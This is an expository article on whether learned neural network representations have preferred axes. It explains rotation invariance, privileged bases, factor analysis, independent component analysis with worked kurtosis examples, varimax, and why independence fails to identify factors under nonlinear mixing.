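# Finding concepts and preferred axes in learned representations without labels

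## What is a basis, and in what senses can one be preferred?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The list a layer produces for a given input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer, and its numbers are *activations*. Training adjusts the network's weights, the constants in these computations, until the outputs are good, but it does not assign a meaning to any activation. Researchers would like to know which concepts the activations represent, preferably without choosing the concepts beforehand and labelling thousands of examples of each.

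A list of n numbers is a vector, a point in a space of n dimensions, and the numbers are its coordinates along n axes. Such a set of axes is a *basis*. The simplest bases have perpendicular axes with the same scale, and a rotation (perhaps with a flip) turns any of these into any other. There are infinitely many, and switching between them changes the coordinates but doesn't move the points. So if the third number in the list goes up for pictures of dogs, that could reflect how the network works or only the choice of axes.

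### One cloud of points, two sets of axes

Suppose a layer has only two units, each of which computes one number in the list. The first gives 5 for every dog in a picture, and the second gives 5 for every car. If we turn the axes counterclockwise by about 37 degrees (cosine 0.8, sine 0.6), a point with coordinates (x, y) gets the new coordinates (0.8x + 0.6y, −0.6x + 0.8y).

| Picture | Original axes | Turned axes |
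|---|---|---|
| One dog | (5, 0) | (4, −3) |
| Two dogs | (10, 0) | (8, −6) |
| One car | (0, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Two cars | (0, 10) | (6, 8) |

Turning the axes changes every coordinate but preserves the distances between points. For example, the squared distance from "one dog" to "one car" is 5² + 5² = 50 on the original axes and 1² + 7² = 50 on the turned ones. In any number of dimensions, if Q is a rotation matrix, Qa − Qb has the same length as a − b.

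Turning the axes removes the zeros. On the original axes, each picture has only one nonzero coordinate. On the turned axes, the first coordinate is 8 for two dogs and 6 for two cars, so someone who looked only at that coordinate would conclude that it responds to both. All the information is still there, though. "Dog" is now the direction (0.8, −0.6), and measuring how far each point lies along that direction still gives 10 for two dogs and 0 for two cars.

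A later layer can undo a change of basis made in an earlier one. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) show this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* for a network that only multiplies by two matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Inserting any rotation O after the first matrix and its inverse before the second gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which is the same function. The outputs are identical but the middle units now compute something else, so the network's function doesn't determine what a single unit represents.

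### Neurons, the residual stream and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each word or word fragment of the text, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. Some layers, the attention layers, move information between positions in the text. The others, the *MLP blocks*, work on one position at a time. An MLP block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers separately, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. A *neuron* is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP block, read after the nonlinear function. (Some authors also use the word for single coordinates of the residual stream, which causes a fair amount of confusion, because no such function acts on those.)

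The nonlinear function makes the choice of axes matter. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. On the original axes, it leaves "one dog", (5, 0), unchanged. On the turned axes, the same point is (4, −3), and ReLU changes it to (4, 0). ReLU also changes (4, −1) to (4, 0), so no later layer can recover the original point.

Concepts can lie along directions that are not axes. In word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", so something like gender seems to be a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises this by giving each *feature*, a property of the input, its own direction. The activation vector is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

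"Toy Models of Superposition" discusses why a feature is hard to define. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes whatever a network has discovered and people have not. The paper loosely defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and describes this definition as slightly circular. The definition also assumes that features should end up in individual neurons.

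In practice, many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy models. But a polysemantic unit is not by itself evidence of superposition. The dog-and-car layer has enough dimensions for its two features, yet on the turned axes each coordinate still responds to both dogs and cars.

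### When do the data fix the axes?

Statisticians encountered this problem in factor analysis, long before large neural networks existed. Factor analysis explains many measurements by a few hidden causes. Its model is x = Bz + noise, where z holds the hidden factors and the matrix B describes how each factor affects each measurement. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) explains the standard difficulty. If we rotate the factors and apply the opposite rotation to B, the product Bz is unchanged. If the factors also follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, rotating them doesn't change their distribution. Infinitely many versions of B then fit the data equally well, and more data will not distinguish between them.

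A quantity is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes. For axes, these are usually changes of order, sign and scale, such as putting "car" before "dog" or reversing the direction of the dog axis. A 37-degree rotation is not harmless, so identifying the axes requires an assumption that a rotation would break. In the table, it would be enough to assume that each picture uses only one coordinate.

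Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two kinds of identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that training the same model again gives the same representation, up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the factors that generated the data. Only statistical identifiability can be checked directly, since nobody knows the true factors behind English prose. That check is still worth doing first because, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, a method whose runs give inconsistent results cannot be reliably recovering the truth.

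### Four senses of "preferred"

People who call a basis special, natural, canonical or privileged may mean any of four things.

1. The network's design or training acts differently along these axes than along others. This is a *privileged* basis in the sense of Elhage and colleagues. Their test is whether one could transform the representation, undo the transformation in the next weights, and have an identical model. If so, the basis is not privileged.
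2. The statistics of the data single the axes out. The cloud of activations has a shape, and some property of that shape, such as its zeros or its directions of greatest spread, picks out one set of axes.
3. Independently trained systems arrive at the same axes. The basis is *convergent*.
4. The axes match concepts that people recognise. The basis is *interpretable*.

Researchers use the term "privileged" loosely. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both convergent and interpretable axes, but separates the two claims. Convergence can be tested without any notion of meaning, while a claim about content has to be tested against an outside target. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) requires the axes of a privileged basis to be unique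 and also to align with the network's training objective.

Special hardware does not guarantee special statistics, special statistics do not guarantee agreement, and agreement does not guarantee meaning.

Suppose the inputs to a ReLU follow a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction. The coordinate axes are privileged because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, but the inputs' statistics don't favour any axes.

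The statistics of one network's representations can single out axes that may not recur in another network. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data spread most, and these are unique unless there are ties. But the theory that Nelson, Fumero and colleagues build on guarantees only that the last representations before the output in retrained language models match up to an unknown linear transformation. That transformation can stretch and skew the data, changing the directions of greatest spread, so two networks could hold the same information but have different principal components.

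Models can converge on an axis that matches no human concept. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, has found a chemical structure that matters for folding but that no chemist would at first understand. Every good protein model might find it too, which would make the axis convergent even though people had no word for it.

Some axes are plainly special but have no evident meaning. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream carry values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a model with 200 million weights. They then trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. The outliers vanished from the stream, and the models performed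 essentially as well as before, so whatever those coordinates carry does not have to lie on an axis for the model to work. They tentatively attribute the outliers to a quirk of the training algorithm.

PCA defines a basis without special hardware. Moran and Aragam remark that its factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. Word embeddings, by contrast, have a meaningful gender direction, but there is no reason to look at their individual coordinates.

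Brown and colleagues give an example of privileged axes that do not converge across networks. They took a small image classifier, rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. Retraining could not repair the damage, so the original axes mattered. But when they trained two networks from different random starting points and paired up their units as well as possible, the pairs were far from identical, even in very wide networks. It seems that a network needs a suitable basis, but that many bases are suitable. Convergence is also a matter of degree. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that image classifiers trained from different starting points match better on their own axes than on randomly rotated ones, but the match could still be poor.

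### What hangs on it

If the axes of a representation are arbitrary in all four senses, studying single units is no more useful than studying random directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised this possibility early, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They collected the images that most strongly activated a given unit, which was the usual way of finding out what the unit detects. These images had something in common, such as digits with a similar stroke. But so did the images that most strongly activated random directions, which are random mixtures of all the units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in its individual units.

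Their evidence was rows of pictures that looked alike. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted concepts instead. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions showing each of more than a thousand visual concepts, from colours to whole scenes. They called a unit a detector for a concept if the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent overlapped enough with the regions marked for that concept. They counted the distinct concepts that had a detector in one 256-unit layer of a network trained to recognise places, then rotated the layer at random and counted again. The number fell by 80 percent, and partial rotations reduced it by less. The rotated layer was exactly as useful for classification as the original, because the next layer could begin by undoing the rotation.

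I don't think the two results conflict as much as they first appear to.

A fifth of the detectors remained after the rotation, so a random direction does sometimes pick out a concept. Rows of similar-looking pictures can show that this happens, but not whether it happens as often as it does for units. Counting the detectors shows that units match concepts clearly more often than random directions do, at least in that layer and for labeled concepts. This advantage also seems to depend on the layer having a nonlinear function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the rotation test on layers without one and finds that rotating the units no longer makes them less interpretable.

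Whether the axes are preferred determines which tools make sense. Many standard methods for comparing two networks, or a network with a brain, use only the distances between points. These methods lose nothing if the axes are arbitrary, but if the axes are preferred, they miss part of what the systems share, as de Varda and colleagues argue. Preferred axes also make it reasonable to interpret single units. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, do not rule out preferred axes, because such a neuron can still carry more information about one of those things than a random mixture of all the units would. So the original axes should always be compared with rotated ones.

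## When do the statistics of data single out a set of axes?

Suppose a few thousand students sit an exam of forty questions, and a psychologist thinks that two abilities explain most of the differences in their marks. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, use an exam like this to introduce factor analysis. In the model x = Bz + noise, x is now one student's list of marks, z holds that student's two abilities, and B gives how much each question draws on each ability. As before, a rotation Q of the abilities and the opposite rotation Qᵀ of B cancel out:

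Bz = (BQᵀ)(Qz).

The two versions predict the same marks but may have quite different psychological meanings. If the original abilities are linguistic and mathematical, a 45-degree rotation replaces them (up to scale) with their sum and their difference, which a psychologist might interpret as general ability and a relative strength in language over mathematics.

Anderson and Rubin proved this equivalence for Gaussian factors in 1956. Rohe and Zeng point out that statistics textbooks report this result and then recommend rotating the factors anyway, because rotation often makes them easier to interpret in practice. Rohe and Zeng argue that this works because the factors in successful applications aren't Gaussian. To see why non-Gaussian factors help, we first need to know how much correlations alone can determine.

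### What correlations leave open

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of every measurement and the covariance of every pair, to find the directions of greatest spread in the data. The data's coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated.

But hidden causes need not lie along these directions. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, notes that principal directions are always perpendicular. Two abilities can affect scores on overlapping sets of questions, so their directions may not be perpendicular. The principal directions also depend on the units. If one question is marked out of 1,000 and the rest out of 10, the leading component will mostly be that question.

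*Whitening* removes these differences in spread. It usually divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The covariance matrix is then the identity matrix I, and the data have the same variance in every direction. Applying a rotation matrix Q to the data changes the covariance matrix to QIQᵀ, which is still I. The means, variances and correlations of whitened data therefore do not single out a set of axes.

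Whitening still reduces the number of unknowns. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain this with the "cocktail-party problem". Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices. This can be written as x = As, where x holds the recordings, s holds the voices, or *sources*, and A holds the weights. The task is to recover both A and s from x alone. If the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, whitening turns A into a matrix that only rotates (and perhaps flips). For n sources, this cuts the unknowns in A from n² to n(n − 1)/2. With two voices, only one angle remains to be found, and with 100 sources, the number of unknowns falls from 10,000 to 4,950.

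### Independence is a stronger condition

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the missing rotation by assuming that the sources are statistically *independent*, so that knowing the value of one gives no information about the others. Uncorrelated variables need not be independent. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of four equally likely points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two coordinates have zero correlation, but if one is 1, the other must be 0. Turning the axes by 45 degrees puts the points at the corners of a square. Each new coordinate is positive or negative with equal chance, whatever the value of the other, so the two are independent. The correlation is zero for both sets of axes, so choosing between them requires the stronger condition of independence.

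It fails to do so for Gaussian sources, for the same reason as in factor analysis. Two independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1 have the joint density

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian sources, s₁ and s₂, depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, so the data cloud is round and any rotation gives another pair of independent coordinates. The converse, which Rohe and Zeng trace to Maxwell in 1860, is that among distributions with independent coordinates, only the Gaussian is unchanged by rotation. Independent sources with any other distribution therefore leave some trace of their axes in the shape of the cloud.

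Mixed Gaussian signals cannot be separated when the order of the data points carries no information. Hyvärinen (2013) notes in *Independent component analysis* that Gaussian signals recorded over time can sometimes be separated if each has a different pattern of correlation with its own past.

Comon's theorem makes the positive result exact. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) restates it roughly as follows. Suppose the sources are independent and non-constant, at most one is Gaussian, and an invertible matrix mixes them. Then any linear transformation of the data that produces independent components recovers the sources, up to order, sign and scale. A recovered voice might be too loud or have an inverted waveform, but it won't contain any of the other voice.

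The proof relies mainly on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem from the 1950s. As stated in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), the theorem is that if two weighted sums of independent sources are themselves independent, then any source with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose someone whitens the data and finds a set of independent components. Each component is a weighted sum of the true sources, so by the theorem each non-Gaussian source appears in exactly one component. If at most one source is Gaussian, no two sources can share a component, because the matrix that links the sources to the components is a rotation (perhaps with a flip) and its columns must be perpendicular. Each component therefore contains exactly one source.

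A single Gaussian source doesn't prevent the data from determining the axes, because there is no second Gaussian source to rotate it with. If there are several, only their directions are ambiguous. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that two ICA descriptions of the same data can disagree only about the directions of Gaussian sources. Forré also shows that the axes can still be identified after Gaussian noise is added, provided that no source itself contains a Gaussian part that could be split off.

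### Finding the axes with kurtosis

The theorem guarantees that the right rotation is unique, but that rotation may still be hard to find. A practical method uses the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves. Mixtures of the sources are such sums, so the least Gaussian directions should be the unmixed sources.

One measure of non-Gaussianity is *excess kurtosis*. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is E[y⁴] − 3, where E means the average. It is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform distribution, and positive for variables that are usually near zero but occasionally large.

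If two independent sources are each zero 90 percent of the time and otherwise +a or −a with equal chance, each has variance 0.1a². The variance is 1 when a is √10, or about 3.16. The fourth moment is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the excess kurtosis is 7.

Mixing the two sources at 45 degrees gives y = (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Both sources are zero 81 percent of the time. Exactly one is active 18 percent of the time, which gives y = ±√5. Both are active the remaining 1 percent of the time, and they are then equally likely to cancel or to give y = ±2√5. The fourth moment is 0.18 × 25 + 0.005 × 400 = 6.5, so the excess kurtosis drops to 3.5.

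If w₁² + w₂² = 1, the excess kurtosis of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ is w₁⁴ times that of s₁ plus w₂⁴ times that of s₂, which gives a quick way to calculate it for other angles.

| Angle between the chosen direction and the s₁ axis | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0° | 7 |
| 15° | 6.1 |
| 30° | 4.4 |
| 45° | 3.5 |
| 60° | 4.4 |
| 75° | 6.1 |
| 90° | 7 |

Someone who has only the whitened mixture can find the two source axes by computing the excess kurtosis at every angle and picking the peaks. If the sources have negative excess kurtosis, the same search works with its absolute value. Forré proves more generally that no mixture of independent sources has a larger absolute excess kurtosis than the most extreme source. The other sources appear as lower peaks.

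### FastICA, step by step

Trying every angle is hopeless in a hundred dimensions. FastICA, a widely used algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja describe, climbs to the peaks instead.

1. Subtract the mean of each measurement and whiten the data.
2. Choose a random direction w of length 1.
3. Project every data point x onto it, which gives y = wᵀx. Then compute w⁺ = E[x g(y)] − E[g′(y)]w, where g is a fixed nonlinear function, g′ is its derivative and the averages run over the data.
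4. Rescale w⁺ to length 1, use it as the new w, and return to step 3 until the direction stops changing.
5. To find another component, start again from a new random direction, and after each update subtract whatever part of it lies along the directions already found.

The kurtosis version of step 3, with g(y) = y³, is easiest to understand when w is written in terms of the true source axes, which the algorithm doesn't know. With unlimited data, the update cubes each weight and multiplies it by that source's excess kurtosis. In our example both sources have the same kurtosis, so only the cubing matters. A start at (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.512, 0.216), which rescales to about (0.92, 0.39). The next round gives about (0.997, 0.075), and after a third the direction is within a thousandth of the first source. A start at exactly 45 degrees would stay there because its weights are equal, but a random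 start has essentially no chance of landing exactly there.

A serious weakness of kurtosis on real data is that fourth powers give outliers enormous influence. In a sample of 1,000 values with variance about 1, a single value of 10 adds 10⁴/1,000 = 10 to the average fourth power, which is more than the entire excess kurtosis of our sparse sources. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as g(y) = tanh(y), which levels off for large values.

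Those functions approximate *negentropy*, the gap between the entropy of a variable and that of a Gaussian with the same variance. Entropy measures unpredictability, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so the gap is zero only for a Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, among uncorrelated components, maximising the total negentropy is equivalent to minimising their mutual information, which measures how far they are from independent. This result justifies looking for non-Gaussian directions, which the central limit theorem suggests only as a heuristic.

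### Thurstone's streaks and Kaiser's varimax

Psychologists had a working answer to the rotation problem well before ICA. In the 1930s and 1940s, Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves as many zeros as possible in the table of factors. He called this *simple structure*, and complained that an idea he found so plausible had met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

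Thurstone turned the axes by hand and judged the result by eye. He plotted the factors two at a time and looked for "radial streaks", with most points at the origin or along two lines and very few elsewhere. He put the axes on the lines if he found them, and warned that no choice of axes would be convincing if the points filled a disc evenly. That is the case of the round Gaussian cloud, though Rohe and Zeng note that Thurstone had no probability model for the factors and didn't cite Maxwell's theorem.

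Henry Kaiser's *varimax* (1958) chooses a rotation by formula instead of by eye. For each factor, it squares all the entries and takes the variance of the squares, then picks the rotation that makes the total variance across factors as large as possible. That variance is high when a few entries are large and the rest are near zero. Rotating whitened principal components doesn't change their average square, so applying varimax to them maximises the total of their average fourth powers, which for centred data is the sum of their kurtoses. Bing, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, note that this is close to the version of FastICA that uses kurtosis and updates all the directions together.

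Rohe and Zeng prove that, with unlimited data, the varimax rotation of the principal components recovers the real factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and each has positive excess kurtosis. They also prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment has positive excess kurtosis if it is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always. Thurstone was therefore informally checking the kurtosis condition when he looked for zeros.

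The five-sixths rule is sufficient but not necessary. By Forré's formula, a symmetric source with values −a, 0 and a has positive excess kurtosis once it is zero more than two thirds of the time. Rohe and Zeng describe positive excess kurtosis as, roughly speaking, having heavier tails than a Gaussian. The three-valued source supports Forré's objection to this common description. It never exceeds a in magnitude, so in one sense it has no tails, yet its kurtosis grows without limit as its nonzero values become rarer.

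Rohe and Zeng tried the method on a modern dataset that recorded which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the leading principal components showed clear streaks at odd angles to the axes. Varimax rotated the axes to line up with the streaks. This is good evidence that the data have preferred axes in the statistical sense, which PCA alone did not find. Someone still has to read the articles to determine what each streak is about.

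Sparsity and independence can also select different axes. For the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) from earlier, varimax keeps the original axes, because each point has one zero coordinate, which makes the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates as large as possible. ICA rotates the axes by 45 degrees, because only the rotated coordinates are independent. If the original axes stood for two concepts that never occur together, most people would say that varimax had found the right axes. Such mutually exclusive concepts are common, and they are never independent.

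### Brain recordings and natural images

Such a method is easier to trust when we know what it should find. Hyvärinen and Oja report an experiment in which 122 magnetic sensors recorded a person's brain activity while the person blinked, moved their eyes sideways and bit their teeth together for up to 20 seconds. The experimenters also put a digital watch a metre from the sensor helmet. FastICA was given no information about these sources. The components it returned included separate ones for the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and the watch, and two for the biting, apparently from two sets of muscles. These sources are physically separate processes whose magnetic fields add up at each sensor, so the data fit the ICA model about as closely as real data do.

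Photographs have no such list of known sources, and two studies from the 1990s became famous for the patterns they found in them. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, cut small patches out of photographs of natural scenes. They searched for a set of patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild every patch accurately. The resulting patterns were small bars and edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. They resembled the stimuli that best drive simple cells, a type of neuron in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex. PCA on the same kind of data gives ripples that extend across the whole patch.

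In *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) looked for independence instead of sparsity and got a similar result. Their method, infomax, trains a one-layer network to maximize the joint entropy of its outputs. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that, with suitable output functions, this is equivalent to fitting the ICA model by maximum likelihood.

The agreement makes sense given the statistics. Most patches of a photograph contain no edge at a given place and angle, so an edge filter's output is usually near zero and occasionally large, which makes it both sparse and strongly non-Gaussian. The images had no labels, yet the recovered axes mean something to people and seem to match what evolution and experience produce in the brain. But linear methods applied to pixels found edges, which are elements of images, rather than objects such as dogs or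 cars.

### When the answer can't be trusted

An ICA algorithm returns components even when the data contain no independent sources, which is often the case. Hyvärinen points out that a linear transformation has a limited number of adjustable weights, while full independence imposes infinitely many conditions, so for most datasets no choice of axes will satisfy them. The remaining dependence is typically that components are active at the same times. For example, two instruments in an orchestra may have uncorrelated waveforms but get louder together, which makes the squared waveforms correlated.

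Hyvärinen reports that ICA often recovers useful components even when they are far from independent. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that the axes are generally still identifiable when the sources are only pairwise mean independent, a weaker condition in which knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another. There are exceptions, and the four-point cloud must be one, since both of its sets of axes meet this condition.

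When sources are almost Gaussian, the peaks in the kurtosis table become so shallow that sampling noise can hide them. The peaks can also vanish entirely for sources that are clearly not Gaussian. For example, a three-valued source that is zero exactly two thirds of the time has an excess kurtosis of 0. The theorem still applies to this source, and we could find it with another measure.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of factors. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, proved that for k factors with the same fixed positive excess kurtosis, varimax almost certainly fails with fewer than roughly k² samples and succeeds once the number of samples exceeds k² by a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 factors, this is on the order of a million samples. As the excess kurtosis shrinks towards zero, the sample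 size they can prove sufficient rises at least in inverse proportion to it, although they leave open whether that many samples are necessary.

The proof of failure uses the fact that a typical data point in k dimensions lies about √k from the origin. One can choose axes that run close to about k/2 of the points, and each of these points then contributes a fourth power of around k². If n is small, these contributions outweigh the advantage of the true axes over all the other points, so the algorithm finds axes that fit chance features of the sample.

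The number of components is also usually unknown. In the newspaper example, Rohe and Zeng computed 50 principal components, discarded 12 dominated by a few unusual articles, and kept 8 of the remaining 38 because of a gap in the components' sizes. Such choices are reasonable, and dropping weak components reduces noise and overfitting. But PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance may contain the interesting structure. Hyvärinen and Oja show a dataset with two obvious clusters that are invisible along the first principal component. Standard ICA also assumes that there are no more sources than measurements.

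Even with good data, the search can stop at the wrong place. Bing and colleagues stress that Rohe and Zeng's guarantee covers the best possible rotation, which the usual varimax algorithms have not been proven to reach. Bing and colleagues' own variant finds one direction at a time and has a guarantee. FastICA can also fail to converge. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran it on a million activations from each of the twelve layers of the language model GPT-2 Small. By a strict criterion, it converged in only two layers before they adapted the procedure.

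Hyvärinen complains that scientists often publish components without any check of this kind, and recommends repeating the analysis from different starting points and on resampled data. A stronger check is to split the data, or use recordings from several people, and test whether the same component appears each time. The test compares the components' similarity with what would be expected if the rotation after whitening were random. A component that passes is a stable feature of the data, but it could still be a blend of two dependent causes, because such a blend can also be stable.

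All these results also assume that the sources mix linearly. If the mixing is nonlinear, independence alone does not determine the axes, even with strongly non-Gaussian sources and unlimited data.

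## Why is independence not enough when the mixing is nonlinear?

The microphones at a cocktail party record weighted sums of voices, but a photograph depends nonlinearly on the scene. For example, how the pixels change when someone moves a cup depends on the cup's colour, its size and the lighting. A more general model is x = f(s), where s holds the sources and f is an unknown, smooth and invertible function.

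*Disentanglement* means trying to recover such sources, or *factors of variation*, with a neural network. In a disentangled representation, moving the cup changes one coordinate and recolouring it changes another. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition.

More changes are harmless here than in the linear case. Cubing one of two independent sources leaves them independent, so independence can't determine the scale along an axis. At best, we can recover the sources up to their order and some invertible stretching of each one. The recovered position of the cup may be in warped units, but it should contain no information about the colour.

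### The β-VAE objective

Most attempts use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). An encoder network turns an image x into a Gaussian distribution over codes z, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. A decoder network then tries to rebuild the image from a code drawn at random from that distribution. In the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, training maximises the average over images of

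E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

- q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image, and E averages over codes drawn from it.
- log p(x|z) is the log probability that the decoder gives to the original image. Accurate reconstructions make it large.
- p(z), the *prior*, is a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. A coordinate with mean μ and variance σ² contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is 0 if the coordinate ignores the image (μ = 0, σ = 1), and about 2.3 for a precise value such as μ = 1, σ = 0.1.
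- β sets the price of that divergence. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and disentanglement work uses larger values.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) explains what a large β does by splitting the average KL term into the information that the codes carry about the images and the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Raising β therefore makes the codes less informative but also pushes their coordinates towards independence. Later variants such as FactorVAE add a penalty aimed only at the dependence between coordinates.

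The hope was that independent coordinates would turn out to be the factors, as they do in linear ICA.

### Any data can be made independent

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that this hope fails without further assumptions. Their construction works for practically any continuous data. For two variables, it replaces x₁ with its distribution function and x₂ with its conditional distribution function:

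y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Height and weight can be converted into two independent coordinates: a person's height percentile and their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, the second percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so knowing the height gives no information about it. Together, the two coordinates still determine the person's height and weight.

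Suppose height and weight follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with correlation 0.6. We can get two independent coordinates for each person by taking the fraction of people who are shorter, then the fraction of people of the same height who weigh less. We could also start with weight, taking the fraction of people who weigh less, then the fraction of people of the same weight who are shorter. For someone of average weight whose height is one standard deviation above average, starting with height gives (0.84, 0.23), while starting with weight gives (0.50, 0.89). Both methods give independent coordinates, but the axes differ, and neither set needs to match the causes of height and weight, such as genes and diet.

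With more variables, the recipe conditions each one on all those before it. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the Darmois construction in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), and note that its outputs are independent even if the true sources were not. So if the map can be any nonlinear function, infinitely many choices give independent outputs, even though for most datasets no linear map does.

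### A theorem about disentanglement

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a related result about factors in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose z has a density and at least two coordinates, all independent. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. The proof builds f in four steps.

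1. Pass each coordinate through its own distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. The data now form a round Gaussian cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud with a matrix that has no zero entries. This mixes all the coordinates but doesn't change the cloud's distribution.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

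Suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation is by 45 degrees.

| Original factors | After f |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (0.50, 0.97) |

Raising only the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both new coordinates. The original cloud is a filled square, and linear ICA could find its axes because a square looks different when rotated. The nonlinear function turns the square into a round cloud before rotating it. A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so linear ICA can't use its shape to find the axes.

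Two models can describe the same images. In one, the factors are z, and a decoder generates images from them. In the other, the factors are f(z), and the decoder first inverts f. Both models assign every image the same probability, so a method that uses only the images must return the same representation in either case. That representation is entangled with respect to at least one of z and f(z).

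The theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, so it doesn't rule out success on real images, which come from particular physical processes. But to succeed, a method must have a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and that preference has to suit the data.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods already had suitable preferences. They trained 12,600 models, using β-VAE and five related methods on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per strength. Four of the datasets contained simple flat shapes, three of them with added colour, noise or background texture. The others contained cars, toys and coloured solids. The true factors were known, so they could score every model on six measures of disentanglement.

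The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent came from the random seed. The seed had enough effect that a run with a poor setting often beat a run with a good one.

Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels did not reliably pick out the disentangled models, so users could not rely on them to recognise a good run. The researchers also chose the best settings on one dataset and tried them on others. With a new seed on the same dataset and measure, these settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7 percent of the time. This fell to 59.3 percent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 percent when the measure also changed.

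The methods mostly achieved independence in the noisy codes drawn from the encoder, which are what their penalties apply to. However, people who use the representation usually take the means instead. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy codes less correlated but the means more correlated.

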